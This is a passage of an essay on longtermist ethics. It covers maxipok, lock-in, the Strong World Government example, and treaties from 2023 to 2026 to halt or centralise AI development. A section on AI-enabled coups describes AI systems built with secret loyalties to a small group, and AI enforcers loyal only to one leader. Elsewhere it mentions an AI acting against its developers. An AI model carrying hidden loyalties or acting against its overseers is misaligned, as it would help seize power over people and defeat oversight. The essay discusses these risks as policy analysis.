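Evidence from past regimes is of limited use. Immortal leaders would avoid Caplan's problem of succession, but *AGI and Lock-in* reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. Something else, such as a coup, usually brings dictators down first, but loyal AI soldiers and police might prevent coups too.

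### A world order fixed before abolition

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill used the history of slavery to show the harm early lock-in could do. If the great powers of 1750 had had the technology to lock in values and, tired of war, had agreed on a permanent constitution for the world, it would probably have protected the slave trade. The world would have been at peace, but millions of people would still be slaves. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, writes that most Britons of that century who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it an unalterable fact.

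The diplomats of 1750 could have followed maxipok conscientiously and still signed. They would have judged a peaceful world with slavery to be an OK outcome because they did not see what was wrong with slavery. Counting terrible futures as existential catastrophes protects people only from the terrible features they can recognize, or at least suspect.

In 1977, Seymour Drescher showed that Britain's slave economy was still thriving before abolition. This largely refuted the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less profitable, and it weakens the objection that slavery was dying anyway. MacAskill adds that abolition raised the price of sugar in Britain by about half, and that the government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40% of its annual expenditure. From 1807 to 1867, Britain also spent almost 2% of its national income each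 year suppressing other countries' slave trades.

According to Wyman-McCarthy, almost all scholars of abolition now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, but they disagree about how easily it could have failed. The historian David Eltis thinks the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing of the British campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution. The 80,000 Hours podcast reports that Brown thinks no argument for inevitability works, so slavery could plausibly still have been widespread in 2023. Brown emphasizes chance circumstances, while MacAskill emphasizes the activists' choices.

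The philosopher Eric Schliesser complained in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2* that MacAskill gives moral persuasion the credit for abolition and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. This criticism makes the thought experiment more alarming, because an AI enforcing a constitution might have tolerated pamphlets against slavery but would have crushed the revolution in Haiti and the Jamaican rebellion of 1831, which helped persuade Parliament to act.

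If abolition was an accident, however, the example is less reassuring about waiting, because a world that keeps its values open can also have bad accidents. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers more than a century after Britain banned the slave trade, and slavery in China receded and returned several times over the centuries. This history is good evidence that people can be blind to a terrible wrong, but weaker evidence that they will see it if given more time.

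### Reflecting before choosing

Toby Ord's answer in *The Precipice* (2020) was a three-stage plan. As van der Merwe and Stafforini summarize it, humanity should first reach "existential security", a stable state in which existential risk is negligible. It should then spend a long time thinking about what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Ord calls the second stage the long reflection. MacAskill also supports a long reflection, and thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on it before people lock in any values or spread to other stars.

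Security has to come first because even a small yearly risk adds up. The table shows how much better the future would have to become, on average, to make up for the chance that something goes permanently wrong during the reflection. The table leaves out the small loss from starting later.

| Yearly risk during the reflection | Improvement needed after 100 years | Improvement needed after 1,000 years |
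|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 172% |

For someone following maxipok, the same percentages apply to the probability that the future that people finally choose is OK. If that probability is already above 37%, a thousand years of reflection at a yearly risk of 0.1% cannot be worthwhile, because even raising it to 100% would not make up for the risk.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether reflection might be dangerous, since if moral progress is a random walk and the present is a lucky result, a thousand more years might undo it. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, but he conceded that this is "a weak force, unfortunately".

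A culture can become dominant by conquering its neighbours, having more children or attracting more immigrants, whether or not its values are better. The long reflection may therefore need protection from these forces. MacAskill suggested protecting free speech and preventing any one country from becoming too populous. He called this the "lock-in paradox", because people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

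Hanson thought this remedy was more dangerous than the problem it was meant to solve. An authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could impose its own values on all of them, and he expected values to converge much faster under it than under competition. He also doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values in the past. The yearly risk in the table therefore has to include the chance that whoever oversees the reflection never lets it end.

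In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser objected that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without its consent. MacAskill wants the values that guide the future to be open-minded and exploratory, but many people hold closed-minded values and do not want to explore. Excluding these people from the reflection on values would settle an important question in advance, but if they took part, the participants might never agree on anything.

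Having no guardian is also dangerous. MacAskill warned that the ideologies with the strongest armies would eventually suppress the rest. He also thought that a credible guarantee against anyone winning permanently would remove the pressure to win first, giving developers of advanced AI less reason to neglect safety. This is a good argument for a narrow agreement against seizing the world, but not for a general power to supervise how cultures compete, which is what worried Hanson most.

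### How a decent future could lose most of its value

Centuries of delay and a powerful guardian are a lot to accept for the sake of reflection, but they make more sense if futures that look good to people now would miss most of the possible value. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that such futures would.

Moorhouse and MacAskill began with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with little animal suffering and a restored natural world. Even this society might contain an enormous mistake. It might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give them votes and lose everything distinctively human once they outnumber humans. It might fill the future with blissful minds when achievement and friendship matter more, or the reverse. They took no side on these questions, but argued that often no choice is safe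 on every reasonable view.

They suggested that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If a society scores 90% on each of five factors, it achieves 59% of the possible value. If one score falls to 10% and the other four stay at 90%, it achieves less than 7%. When all five scores are random numbers between 0 and 100%, the average future achieves about 3%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which seem easy to produce.

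The result also depends on how value grows with scale. If it grows in proportion to resources, a wonderful civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A ceiling on value may not solve this problem. If one happy star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and suffering counts separately and just as heavily, a single star system of misery in a civilization of 10²² stars would subtract half of all achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill found only a narrow class of views on which a near-best future is easy to reach, and they thought those views had serious problems.

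Their measure of value makes this conclusion hard to accept. On their definition, a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that lesser future for certain. Few people would take that gamble over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Perhaps they cannot imagine how good the best future would be, but their reluctance is still a reason to doubt the more demanding theories. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse himself warned against thinking of a future as barren when it has a tiny fraction of the possible value.

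These theories also pose a problem for maxipok. If the common-sense utopia achieves 3% of the possible value, it falls below any plausible threshold for an OK outcome. A world of happy, free people would then be in the same category as extinction, and maxipok would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

Such losses matter most if early choices last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gave space settlement as an example. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them indefinitely. He calculated that sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to the other galaxies within reach, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. People could therefore divide up the star systems soon after AI produces very rapid industrial growth, under whatever rules they had at the time.

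He estimated that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's possible value, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgment, and Hanson, for one, would give it much less weight.

MacAskill also questioned whether preventing extinction is as special as it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thought it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he put the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. By these estimates, human extinction would leave the region empty in at most a quarter of cases. In the others, the value of preventing extinction depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements.

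### Fixing a procedure instead of values

A society can try to get the safety of lock-in without making all its opinions permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. AI systems might enforce a ban on engineered plagues and guarantee free elections, but leave everything else to the voters. *Beyond Existential Risk* also proposes requiring explicit reauthorization of major international laws.

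In the example at the start of this section, suppose such a procedure reduces the chance of tyranny from 30% to 10%. Its expected value is then 82, higher than that of fixing today's values or leaving everything open. Under Maxipok, the procedure is also better than fixing today's values unless people are at least 90% sure that those values would lead to an OK future.

But some procedures allow revision only in theory. The American Constitution of 1787 allowed amendments, but until 1808 it barred any that would have stopped the import of slaves. After that, an amendment still needed the approval of three quarters of the states. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery. If all 15 had refused, abolition would have required 45 free states. The states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865, after a civil war that an AI-enforced constitution would have prevented.

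A procedure for correcting mistakes also needs people who can disagree with the founders. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be artificial, and that their makers will choose what those minds want. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's values too. A dictator would then have no need for surveillance, because he could have subjects who sincerely approved of him. If each generation in a democracy made sure that the next one shared its moral views, the country could hold free elections for a million years without anyone voting to change anything important.

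## Survival at the price of a somewhat worse future: the argument of 2026

People might live well under a permanent, mostly benign world authority, but with a little less freedom and variety than they could have had. Such a loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definitions, so it carries no weight under maxipok. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi built their case against the rule around an example of this kind in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026).

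### Strong World Government

In the example, called Strong World Government, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments must decide whether to unite under a strong world government. Uniting would reduce the risk that bioterrorists cause human extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times.

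Maxipok favours the government because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. In *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi object that this would mean saving the world "in a way that makes it worse".

To show what the rule leaves out, they split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero. The letter b marks the baseline, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on the action, and x marks the action itself. The action changes expected value by

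Px × Kx − Pb × Kb.

Adding and subtracting Px × Kb, then regrouping, gives

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In Strong World Government, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. If Kb is set to 1, Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so expected value falls by 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone following maxipok counts only the gain of 0.01.

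The exact split is partly a convention. It values the added safety at the old quality of the future, but one could just as well use the new quality, which would make the two terms 0.0095 and −0.0495 and leave the total unchanged. The choice matters more when the risk and the quality of the future both change a lot. If a government cut the risk of extinction from 50% to zero and halved the value of the future, the existential impact would be 0.5 by the first method and 0.25 by the second. So there may be no single answer to how much of an action's value comes from reducing existential risk, but deciding which action is best requires only the total.

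### When the government is worth having

If everything else stays the same, the world government is worth having once the initial risk of extinction exceeds 5%. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about one in 30, or 3.3%. Even if the government eliminated all of that risk, it would lose more value than it saved.

The table shows how some other changes affect the result.

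| Version of the case | Expected value without the government | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| The initial extinction risk is 10% | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| The loss has only a 20% chance of being permanent, and is otherwise negligible | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| An unrelated 50% risk of extinction remains either way | 0.495 | 0.475 |
| Without the government, the 1% risk recurs in each of six centuries | 0.941 | 0.950 |

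The most important factor is how long the loss lasts. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. The value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. Extinction removes all the area that would have followed, while Strong World Government lowers the whole curve by a twentieth. In a future that would last a billion years at a steady level, a government that fell after 10,000 years and had no lasting effects would remove only a two-millionth of the area. The added safety would be worth 20,000 times as much as this loss. The loss would have to last 200 million years to cancel the gain.

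Nobody founding a world government could know how long it would last, but they could have good reason to reject it without being sure it would be permanent. In this example, the two options are equally good if the government has a 20% chance of being permanent, and the government is the worse option if the chance is any higher.

A sceptic might put the chance far lower, on the grounds that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships and world wars. MacAskill and Assadi call this view "persistence skepticism". It would justify forming the world government, but not maxipok, because the effects of even the worst tyranny would fade too. Only the survival of civilization would matter, so the sceptic should follow the survival-only rule. MacAskill and Assadi reject this view, mainly because of AI and space settlement, and think lock-in this century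 is at least as likely as extinction.

Risks that the government does not affect do not change which option is better. An unrelated 50% risk of extinction halves both the gain and the loss. If the government also reduced that risk, it could be worth having. If the total risk were 20%, for example, the government would have to reduce it to below about 15.8% to make up for the permanent 5% loss.

The original example also counts only the danger from bioterrorism this century. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in every later century and the government always stopped them, the government would be the better choice if the danger lasted at least six centuries. But people might find a defence sooner, and the permanent government would then remain after the danger it was set up to prevent had passed.

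The example leaves out Caplan's main worry, that a world government might turn totalitarian. If the chance of a permanent tyranny were above 1%, maxipok itself would rule out the government. The counterexample therefore needs a government that reliably makes the future slightly worse and almost never makes it terrible, which no one could guarantee of a real world government.

### Beckstead's argument and Bostrom's reply

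Nick Beckstead had made the general case for smaller but lasting changes in 2013, without a numerical example. He called them "trajectory changes" and modelled them on path dependence. Typewriter makers chose the QWERTY keyboard for their own convenience, and it survived because so many people learned to use it. By contrast, if Thomas Edison hadn't invented his light bulb, somebody else would soon have invented one. Beckstead thought values, legal systems and social norms might sometimes be more like the keyboard.

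When a reader asked Beckstead for flaws that a future society could never fix, he suggested a constitution that favours some classes of people and requires a large supermajority to change. He also suggested a market that divides up the resources of space according to wealth at the time, so that people who would use the resources well get too small a share. In both cases, the future would be some fraction worse than it could have been. Beckstead admitted that he had no quantitative argument that such changes were as important as existential risk.

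Bostrom replied partly by appealing to the purpose of a rule. He said that weakening a principle always makes it more likely to be correct, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and has achieved "perfect sterility". This is a fair warning about expected value, which gives the right answer in Strong World Government only because someone has supplied the numbers.

He also conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the future might vary accordingly. Strong World Government involves this kind of loss. But he thought many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time, whatever their initial flaws. If so, the 5% loss would gradually disappear.

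### Nearly worthless or nearly perfect futures

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns Bostrom's suggestion into an assumption called Dichotomy. Under this assumption, possible futures fall almost entirely into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with a particular high value. Nothing people do can move the future outside these clusters, so they can only make the good one more likely.

This assumption would protect maxipok from the counterexample in Strong World Government by changing what a 5% loss means. If every future is worth either about 0 or about 1, the loss must be a 5% chance of a worthless future, rather than a future worth 0.95. The probability of an OK outcome would then fall from 99% to 95%, and the government would be the worse choice under maxipok, as it is under expected value.

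MacAskill explained earlier why the assumption suits extinction better than other losses. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a discussion of Ord's work, he treated the value of the future as its average value multiplied by its duration. Duration is plausibly all-or-nothing, since humanity may either die out within a thousand years or survive for billions. But average value could be anywhere between the worst and the best possible, so he saw no reason to consider only drastic changes to it.

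Three main arguments support Dichotomy, and each applies differently to the world government. The first is Bostrom's idea of convergence. Perhaps any civilization that achieves 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. One reason to expect this is that very rich people eventually run out of ways to benefit themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend the rest of their wealth.

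But they might spend it on endless temples to a favourite god, or on competing to be the richest person alive. An immortal dictator might understand what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. People also seem less likely to correct their values under a world government that reduces moral diversity, because fewer of them would argue for different ones.

Another argument for maxipok is that value has a ceiling. If almost any decent civilization comes close to it, slightly tighter control would hardly matter. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach and high enough that the world has not nearly reached it already. Suffering may have no such limit, in which case a tiny chance of filling space with misery could outweigh a likely utopia. Someone who accepted this view might conclude that human extinction would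 be good, which would contradict maxipok.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other. A civilization would then achieve a great deal if it chose that use and almost nothing otherwise. There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound.

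*Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life so far and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. Anyone who prefers the guarantee values the best possible experience at less than a thousand times the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi leave open whether this preference only shows a lack of imagination.

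### Divided resources

Their main objection applies even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of space, and some may use their share well while others waste it. Suppose one group settles 60% of the reachable star systems and uses them perfectly, while another settles 40% and creates nothing of value. The future is then worth 60% of the maximum. A treaty signed this century that raised the first group's share to 61% would add as much value as cutting extinction risk by about 1.7 percentage points, without preventing any catastrophe.

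Individuals can divide their own resources in the same way, spending some on themselves, some on good causes and some on causes they wrongly think are good. Either kind of division can produce a future anywhere between worthless and perfect.

But if enough groups divide the resources, their differences may average out. Suppose each group independently has an even chance of using its share perfectly or wasting it. With two equal groups, the future could be worth 0%, 50% or 100% of the maximum. With 10,000 equal groups, it would very likely be worth between 49% and 51%. Nearly all surviving futures would then be about equally good, and extinction would again be the main thing to avoid.

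This reply depends on the groups being independent. If most of them inherited their values from a few countries or companies on Earth, they would share the same mistakes. The reply also does not help with Strong World Government, because a single authority would lower the value of every group's future at once.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If people do not know whether futures fall into two clusters or vary by degrees, averaging the probability distributions for the two cases gives a distribution that includes many futures in between.

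However, uncertainty about Dichotomy can also help maxipok, even in the paper's own example. Suppose Dichotomy is true with probability c, in which case the government's 5% average loss is a 5% chance of a worthless future. Otherwise, the loss is a certain 5%. The probability of an OK outcome with the government is then 1 − 0.05c, which is below 99% whenever c is above 20%. Someone who gave Dichotomy even odds would therefore reject the government under maxipok. At those odds, the rule would still go wrong with a milder government, but only if its average loss was between 1% and 2%, a much narrower range.

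### Replies to the paper

Some readers objected that a rule of thumb can be more or less useful, but not false. *Beyond Existential Risk* replaces Bostrom's wording with the stronger claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that achieves nearly the greatest possible overall impact (say, 90% of it) must also achieve nearly the greatest possible existential impact (say, 88%). Strong World Government contradicts this claim, because the best option is to do nothing, which has zero existential impact. But Bostrom never claimed that the two kinds of impact always go together so closely. To show that people should stop using maxipok, a critic would have to show that, given how little people know, they would make better decisions with some other rule.

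That standard is reasonable, but the paper does not meet it. It does show where to look for failures, which a random counterexample would not. If lock-in is as likely this century as extinction, many of the most important decisions could be ones that affect how good the future is.

Other defenders accept that some futures lie in between but think they are rare. On this view, most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would reduce the future's value by more than 90%, so they already count as existential catastrophes. Suppose there are ten equally likely lock-ins, nine of which would reduce that value by 95% and one by 5%. Someone following Maxipok would ignore the mild one, but it accounts for only about 0.6% of the total expected loss.

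This supports maxipok more strongly as a guide to which lock-ins to worry about than as a way to choose between safety measures. Someone following maxipok will have rejected most of the measures that bring terrible lock-ins, so the measures still under consideration will tend to bring mild ones. Supporters of these measures will also have designed them to look mild. Lock-ins in the middle range could therefore be rare overall but common among those that result from measures maxipok recommends.

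A more political reply is that rivals can agree on survival more easily than on what the future should be like. The United States, China and Russia all have reasons to prevent extinction, but each would resist a permanent set of values chosen by the others. Suppose a treaty that would cut extinction risk by half a percentage point has a 90% chance of success, while a treaty that would make the future 2% better has a 10% chance. The first has more than twice the expected value, although the second would do more good if it succeeded. If countries stopped seeking agreement, one that gained a decisive lead might try to impose its own vision on everyone else.

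This is a good reason to make survival the aim of a treaty. But a strong world government would require the rivals to agree on a particular government, so in that case following maxipok would mean pursuing one of the hardest options to negotiate. Some ways to avoid lock-in might be easier, such as a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, because no country would have to accept another's values.

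A reader of MacAskill and Assadi had a more basic complaint, that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI might make people safer, or it might let less careful developers get ahead. This is a problem for anyone using maxipok, but at least as serious a problem for the rule's critics, who have to know both how an action affects existential risk and whether it would make the surviving future better.

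### The revised rules compared

A third option makes the alternatives to maxipok easier to compare. Suppose governments could instead create a limited authority to inspect biological laboratories, which its members had to vote regularly to renew. The numbers for this authority are invented.

| | No world government | Strong world government | Limited authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 99% | 100% | 99.8% |
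| Value if humanity survives | 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Expected value | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.993 |

The survival-only rule and maxipok both favour the strong government, since every future here in which humanity survives is an OK outcome. If the strong government also had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, maxipok would favour the limited authority, but the survival-only rule would still favour the strong government.

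The limited authority has the highest expected value, but only by a small margin. If it lowered the value of the future by 1% instead of 0.5%, having no world government would be slightly better. Nobody could estimate the value of civilization over a billion years that precisely. So comparing expected values gives the right answer when the numbers are known, but in practice people using this method might do little better than guess between these two options. The strong government is worse by a much wider margin.

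MacAskill and Assadi propose that people concerned with the long-term future should work on "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The choice in the table qualifies, because the best and worst options differ by more than 4%. Decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems might also qualify, even if they had no effect on the risk of extinction.

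People can use the threshold to identify decisions that deserve attention, but not to choose between options or to measure how much difference any one person can make. Someone with a one in a million chance of changing a decision worth 0.1% of the future would do only a hundredth as much good as someone who cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Beckstead made a similar point in 2013, warning that a bigger problem is not always a better place to put effort.

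The paper ends with a broader principle: "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur." This could mean delaying irreversible decisions or distributing power more widely. In the table, the principle favors the limited authority, and no one has to calculate expected values to three decimal places to apply it. But if the limited authority is unavailable and the initial risk of extinction is 10%, the strong government has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for no government, so people should accept a bad lock-in. The principle could allow for this by counting extinction as a lock-in too, but people would still have to decide which of the two was worse, and by how much.

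## Proposals to halt or centralise AI development, 2023 to 2026

Strong World Government is a thought experiment, but people have drafted real treaties for a similar reason. They fear that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and they want an authority strong enough to stop anyone from building it too early.

In March 2023 a short open letter asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, published a proposal much longer than either.

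### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. They argued that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also thought a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

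Their draft limits training, the process that gives an AI system its abilities. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Developers may not train the system without a special exemption, for example for medical technology |

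The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025. People could keep using existing models but not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a site open to inspection. Smaller clusters could stay where they were. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

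The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the others could cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its AI projects by other means.

An Executive Council would oversee all this. At first its only members would be the United States and China, but it could admit others later. Each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

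The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment) and governments have strong controls on misuse. Because the council acts only by consensus, either of the two governments could block a proposal to relax the limits, so a halt that everyone intended to be temporary could continue for as long as one of them preferred it. In an emergency, the technical body's director can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

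### A single project

Other proposals would let one organisation continue and stop everyone else. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not work out the rules for enforcing the ban, or say whether countries were likely to agree to it.

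A halt to AI development is supposed to end when the danger does, but the members of a monopoly would have less reason to end it, because it would be most valuable to them once it succeeded.

National proposals to centralise AI development usually aim to reach AGI first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to do this. Such a project might have better security than several companies, but it would join the race that MIRI wants to stop.

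Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty in plain English, tentatively concludes that a project run by several governments is feasible and desirable. A more limited design would centralise only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A single Western project would have the sole right to increase the computing power used for this stage, and could do nothing else. Private companies would compete to turn its models into products, so the project could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its own AI to lobby politicians. It is unclear whether anyone could hold such a powerful organisation to these rules.

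### Coups and concentrated power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) described three ways in which a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Even dictators now need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Second, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that buyers would not detect. Third, a small group could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design to itself.

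Davidson and colleagues recommended auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several groups access to the most capable ones, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is impossible if a single project develops them all.

More AI projects mean more leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each project's leader has a 2% chance of trying. With only one project, nobody else has comparable AI, so an attempt succeeds half the time and the total risk is 1%. With five projects, if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the total risk is about 0.5%, even though an attempt is nearly five times as likely. Five projects are more dangerous than one only if each attempt has more than about a 10% chance of success.

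Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs this against other considerations and finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if AI progress became fast enough, the first successful project might become a world government in practice. People would then get something like Strong World Government without having decided to accept it.

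### How supporters of a halt reply

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor chips. They respond mainly that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it with little public oversight. They argue that halting development would give people time to create institutions that could govern superintelligence.

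This is a strong reply to the assumption that leaving AI companies alone protects freedom, but it is weaker as a defence of what happens after the halt. One suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI project, so the agreement might postpone the problem of concentrated power instead of solving it.

Supporters can also point out that monitoring chips is far less intrusive than monitoring people. The High-tech Panopticon would monitor 8.3 billion people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. If the number is 50,000, the agreement would restrict the work of one person in 166,000, and most people would never meet an inspector.

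But it would stay this limited only if the research ban worked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued for four years, keeping the same limit on abilities would require inspectors to monitor any computer with at least a fifth of the power of one H100, which is roughly a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring home computers would be wrong and might not be possible, so they would restrict the research as well. If the research continued in secret, governments would have to let the limit weaken or start monitoring computers in people's homes.

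Another reply is that a treaty can divide control among its members. The two vetoes would make it hard for either superpower to turn the inspectors against the other, but they would give little protection to the rest of the world, which would have no vote on the council. Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly representing all humanity, independent of governments and AI companies, should set the pace of development. This would be fairer, but an assembly with no army or chip factories would depend on the same governments to enforce its decisions.

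### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the whole approach in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They opposed policies that try to limit who may have powerful AI, which they compared to nuclear non-proliferation. They argued that such limits need ever more intrusive enforcement because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. They also argued that limits leave society dependent on a few developers, so a flaw in one developer's system could cause trouble everywhere at once.

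Narayanan and Kapoor preferred resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, regardless of who has the technology. For example, to prevent people from using AI to make a pathogen, governments can protect the steps that follow the AI's advice, such as ordering DNA. These measures are useful even if the fears about superintelligence are mistaken, whereas restrictions could in that case do lasting damage without any benefit.

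They expected AI to change society over decades, because companies and public bodies take a long time to adopt new tools. The rapid progress of AI models since then does not refute this, because the argument is about adoption. But slow adoption matters less if the danger is an AI system that acts against its developers before most organisations have adopted it. Scher and colleagues add that defences may come too late or not at all. Resilience also depends on some people surviving to recover.

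### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The idea of slowing AI development gained support inside the industry in 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government to develop tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this ability "capability restraint". Developing the tools would not commit anyone to using them, but like Bostrom's unused surveillance system, they would also be available to a later government with other plans.

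In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles to slowing down.

Neither the United States nor China welcomed the idea. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, quoted Trump saying the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". China's state-run Global Times, in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each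 other on AI*, argued that the two countries could make a deal without trust if they agreed in advance on warning signs and on ways of slowing down that each could see the other carrying out.

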